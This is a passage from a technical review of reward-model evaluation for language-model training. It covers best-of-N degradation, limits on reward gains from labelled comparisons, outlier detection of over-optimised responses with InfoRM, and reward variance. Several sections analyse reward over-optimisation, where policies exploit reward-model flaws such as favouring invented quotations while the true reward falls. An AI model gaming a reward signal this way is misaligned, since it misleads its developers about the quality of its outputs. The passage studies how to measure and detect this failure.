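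EPIC and STARC both need a second reward function for comparison, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true one is rarely available outside benchmarks. For disputed preferences, there may not be a single true one. Suppose one group's reward is the number of words in a response and the other's is the negative of that number. The EPIC distance between them is 1, the maximum, so a reward model that matches one group's reward perfectly is as far as possible from the other's.

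### The same problems in a perceptual task

Perceptual judgements have some of these problems too, to a lesser degree. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the difference between the bars, from zero to three steps in either direction, so every pair had a correct answer unless the difference was zero.

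Even so, people's choices depended on more than the bars. The slope relating the size of the difference to the log odds of a choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. At a difference of one step, the least sensitive person would be about 61% accurate and the most sensitive about 94%. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was also associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as moving that bar one step closer to the target. Xing cautions that people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

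A single choice contained 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time contained 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

The main difference from preferences is that all 25 slopes were positive, so pooling the choices weakened the relationship but couldn't reverse or cancel it. In the two-group example, half the slopes for brevity would be positive and half negative, and their average would be zero. The experimenters also knew the true difference for every pair, so Xing could measure each person's sensitivity directly.

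Nobody knows the true difference between two language model responses, but developers could collect more evidence about each comparison. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record how long each decision takes and could release those times. These times might help separate close pairs from clear ones, but they wouldn't show which of two opposed groups a rater belongs to. Identifying a rater's group requires rater IDs and several labels from each person.

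## Whether the measured information survives optimisation

Researchers usually measure what a reward model retains about human judgements on a fixed set of response pairs. Developers then train a policy on the model's scores, which changes the responses the policy writes. Mutual information is an average over inputs, so it can fall to zero on these new responses even if the reward model stays the same.

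If a hidden state contains no information about the preference in 1 pair out of 100, the average information measured on a test set falls by only about 0.01 bits, which is easy to miss. But training against the score can make such pairs typical.

### When the highest scores are wrong

Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs of ordinary responses correctly, but 1% of the policy's responses contain an invented quotation. The reward model scores these above every ordinary response, while people rank them below every ordinary response. If both responses in a pair contain an invented quotation, the reward model ranks them no better than chance.

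Best-of-N selection draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 10, the chance that at least one response contains an invention is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and the selection then always keeps an invention. Take two responses that survived this process. Both are ordinary 81.8% of the time, exactly one is an invention 17.3% of the time, and both are inventions 0.9% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on such pairs is

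0.818 × 90% + 0.173 × 0% + 0.009 × 50% = 74%.

| Responses drawn (N) | Selected responses with an invention | Pairs ranked correctly | Information in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 88% | 0.48 bits |
| 10 | 10% | 74% | 0.17 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 0.09 bits |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.00 bits |

At N = 100, the ranking still contains some information, but it usually puts the wrong response first. At N = 1,000, nearly every pair consists of two inventions and the information is gone. The table is also optimistic, because it assumes 90% accuracy on the ordinary responses that survive selection. Those responses would have closer scores, making them harder to rank.

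A few new labels would reveal the failure. If people labelled 20 pairs from the N = 100 policy, they would disagree with the reward model on about 14, compared with 2 out of 20 ordinary pairs.

### How much improvement a set of labels can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then fell. They also varied the number of training comparisons but found no clear law for its effect.

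Miao and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter proxy and policy. With a standard reward model, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, and reversing 25% of the labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes the number of comparisons. They treat optimisation as choosing from a large collection of possible responses. Each response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Three quantities limit the choice:

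- K, the divergence budget, is the largest average KL divergence, in nats, that the policy may have from its starting point.
- M is the number of labelled comparisons.
- p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. A policy that uses the labels can improve on this by at most

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

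The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum.

**Divergence.** Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response follows the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when the distribution moves by K nats. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels provide no evidence about any other response, so a policy that chooses one of the others earns μ on average. At best, a policy can pick the highest-scoring of the roughly 2pM relevant responses. The expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

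If p = 0.001, 30,000 comparisons provide evidence about roughly 60 relevant responses, and the data limit is about 2.9σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit rises to only 3.6σ.

The divergence budget should grow with the number of comparisons. The divergence of best-of-N selection is conventionally given as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 nats for N = 100. In this example, the two limits meet at 4.1 nats with 30,000 comparisons, equivalent to choosing from about 165 responses, and at 6.4 nats with 300,000 comparisons, equivalent to choosing from about 1,600. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support a choice from about ten times as many responses.

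Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for large budgets and datasets, comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses achieves at least σ√(2 min(K, ln(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. But the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p = 0.001, that takes 8 million comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't cover the two smaller datasets above.

The formula describes a plateau in expected gold reward. In the proof, the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the labels, so a response without evidence gets μ. Optimising harder against that proxy can't lower the expected gold reward. It can fall only if the proxy gives high scores where it lacks evidence, as the reward model that favours invented quotations does.

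### Testing the law with a model as the judge

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N that gave the highest average gold reward.

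They then fitted this peak reward as a + b·f(M), with four choices of f. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance, ln M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. Across all three proxy sizes, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% when the labels always followed the gold scores, and 95% to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't clearly favour √(ln M) over ln M. For the smallest proxy, the difference in fit was never significant, and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Over this range of M, √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M, so the two are hard to tell apart. √(ln M) did fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

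The experiments test the shape of the law but not the limit. None of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons, so no improvement would be possible if the theory were literally true. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, but the theory rules this out by assuming that rewards are independent. The parameter p is a crude substitute for this generalisation, and nobody knows its value for real preference data.

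A model also supplied all the labels and the final scores, so the experiments don't show how the law applies to people who disagree or miss errors. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they list human preferences and policy training as future work. They also used the gold scores to find the best N, which developers can't do in practice.

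### Outliers in InfoRM's representation

Without a gold score, developers need another sign that a policy has moved into territory where the reward model is unreliable. Miao and colleagues look for it in S, the compressed representation from which InfoRM computes its score. They measure how far a new response is from the starting policy's responses with the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

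where s is the new response's representation, and μ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of the starting responses. This measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. For example, suppose S has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that is 0.5 from the mean in the first number has D = 0.5, but one that is 0.5 from the mean in the second has D = 5.

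If the starting representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. In the example, 88% of starting responses would be at least as far out as the first response, and about 4 in a million would be at least as far out as the second. The 2025 extension of InfoRM flags a response when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and measures over-optimisation by the share of responses flagged.

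To check the method, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify over-optimised responses by looking for heavy repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses were much further from the starting distribution than the policy's other responses. During training with a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The researchers' earlier measure, based on clusters of responses, jumped between training steps 600 and 700 in one run.

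The measure was useful for deciding when to stop training. With a standard reward model, stopping based on outliers produced a better policy than the usual KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. Choosing the bottleneck strength by outlier share also gave the same value, β = 0.1, as choosing it by GPT-4's comparisons of the policies. The detector needs InfoRM's representation even when another reward model trains the policy.

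The method has two known failures:

- In a standard reward model's representation, outliers didn't reliably correspond to over-optimised responses.
- Ordinary (Euclidean) distance and cosine distance didn't separate the over-optimised responses, even in InfoRM's representation.

The evidence for detection is mainly plots, which don't show how many bad responses a given threshold would miss or how many good ones it would flag. The researchers also remove unusual starting responses before estimating the covariance, to make the rest closer to normally distributed. This probably makes the test flag more than 1% of ordinary responses.

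The distance measures how unusual a response is, not how bad it is. A policy that learned a better way to answer could produce outliers, while a fault already common in the starting responses might not. GPT-4's three signs cover obvious failures, so the tests provide little information about well-written responses with hidden errors.

Miao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to distrust distant responses. Their argument assumes that the score is a linear function of the representation, with weights estimated from preference pairs. Those pairs provide little evidence about the weights in directions in which responses hardly vary. The worst-case score, over all weights consistent with the data, is the estimated score minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The subtracted term matches the penalty that the 2025 extension adds during policy training. However, a low share of outliers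 under this penalty isn't independent evidence of success, because the penalty reduces the distance directly.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Another response to the shift is to keep adapting the reward model. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's current hidden states into the reward model and retrain a small part of it at every step. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, this raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% and length-controlled win rates by 2.9% to 6.1%.

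The method requires no new labels. For each prompt, it treats the response that the reward model currently scores highest as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. Training on these pairs can help the reward model apply its existing preferences to new kinds of text, but it adds no information about what people want. If the highest-scoring response contains an invented quotation, the update strengthens the reward model's preference for that response.

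### What predicts the quality of the trained policy

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of training also depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

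(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. If their scores differ by 1, the variance is 0.25. If they differ by 0.01, the variance is 10,000 times smaller, and the minimum time is about 22 times longer. The ranking contains one full bit about the preference in both cases, so information in bits can't predict this difference. (Multiplying every score by 100 would increase the variance too, so Razin and colleagues normalise the scores in their experiments.)

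They also prove that a simplified policy can train arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model's accuracy can be as low as 2 divided by the number of possible responses, which is the share of pairs that include any one response. Correctly ranking a single good response against the others can therefore be enough for faster training.

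Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might clearly separate one policy's typical responses but give nearly equal scores to another's. A benchmark with fixed responses therefore can't identify the best reward model for every policy. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

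Developers can measure the variance of a reward model's scores without human labels, but high variance is useful only if the responses humans judge to be better get higher scores. A reward model that gives very high scores to invented quotations has high variance because of that mistake.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so their variance doesn't matter. This fits *RewardBench 2* (2025), in which benchmark accuracy strongly predicted best-of-N performance. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

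Two studies propose more informative benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models. On HelpSteer3, the accuracy of their choices correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also covered their written reasons correlated at 0.95. But the reward models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation with accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict policy quality better than other benchmarks do, for both best-of-N selection and PPO. It also criticises earlier comparisons for measuring policy quality with general-purpose LLM judges that lacked suitable criteria.

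These correlations, like the earlier one for probe accuracy on MRMBench, come from different reward models, policies and definitions of quality, so they don't show which predictor is best. A fair comparison would measure accuracy, variance and probe accuracy on the same varied set of reward models, train the same initial policy with each reward model, and have people judge the resulting policies.
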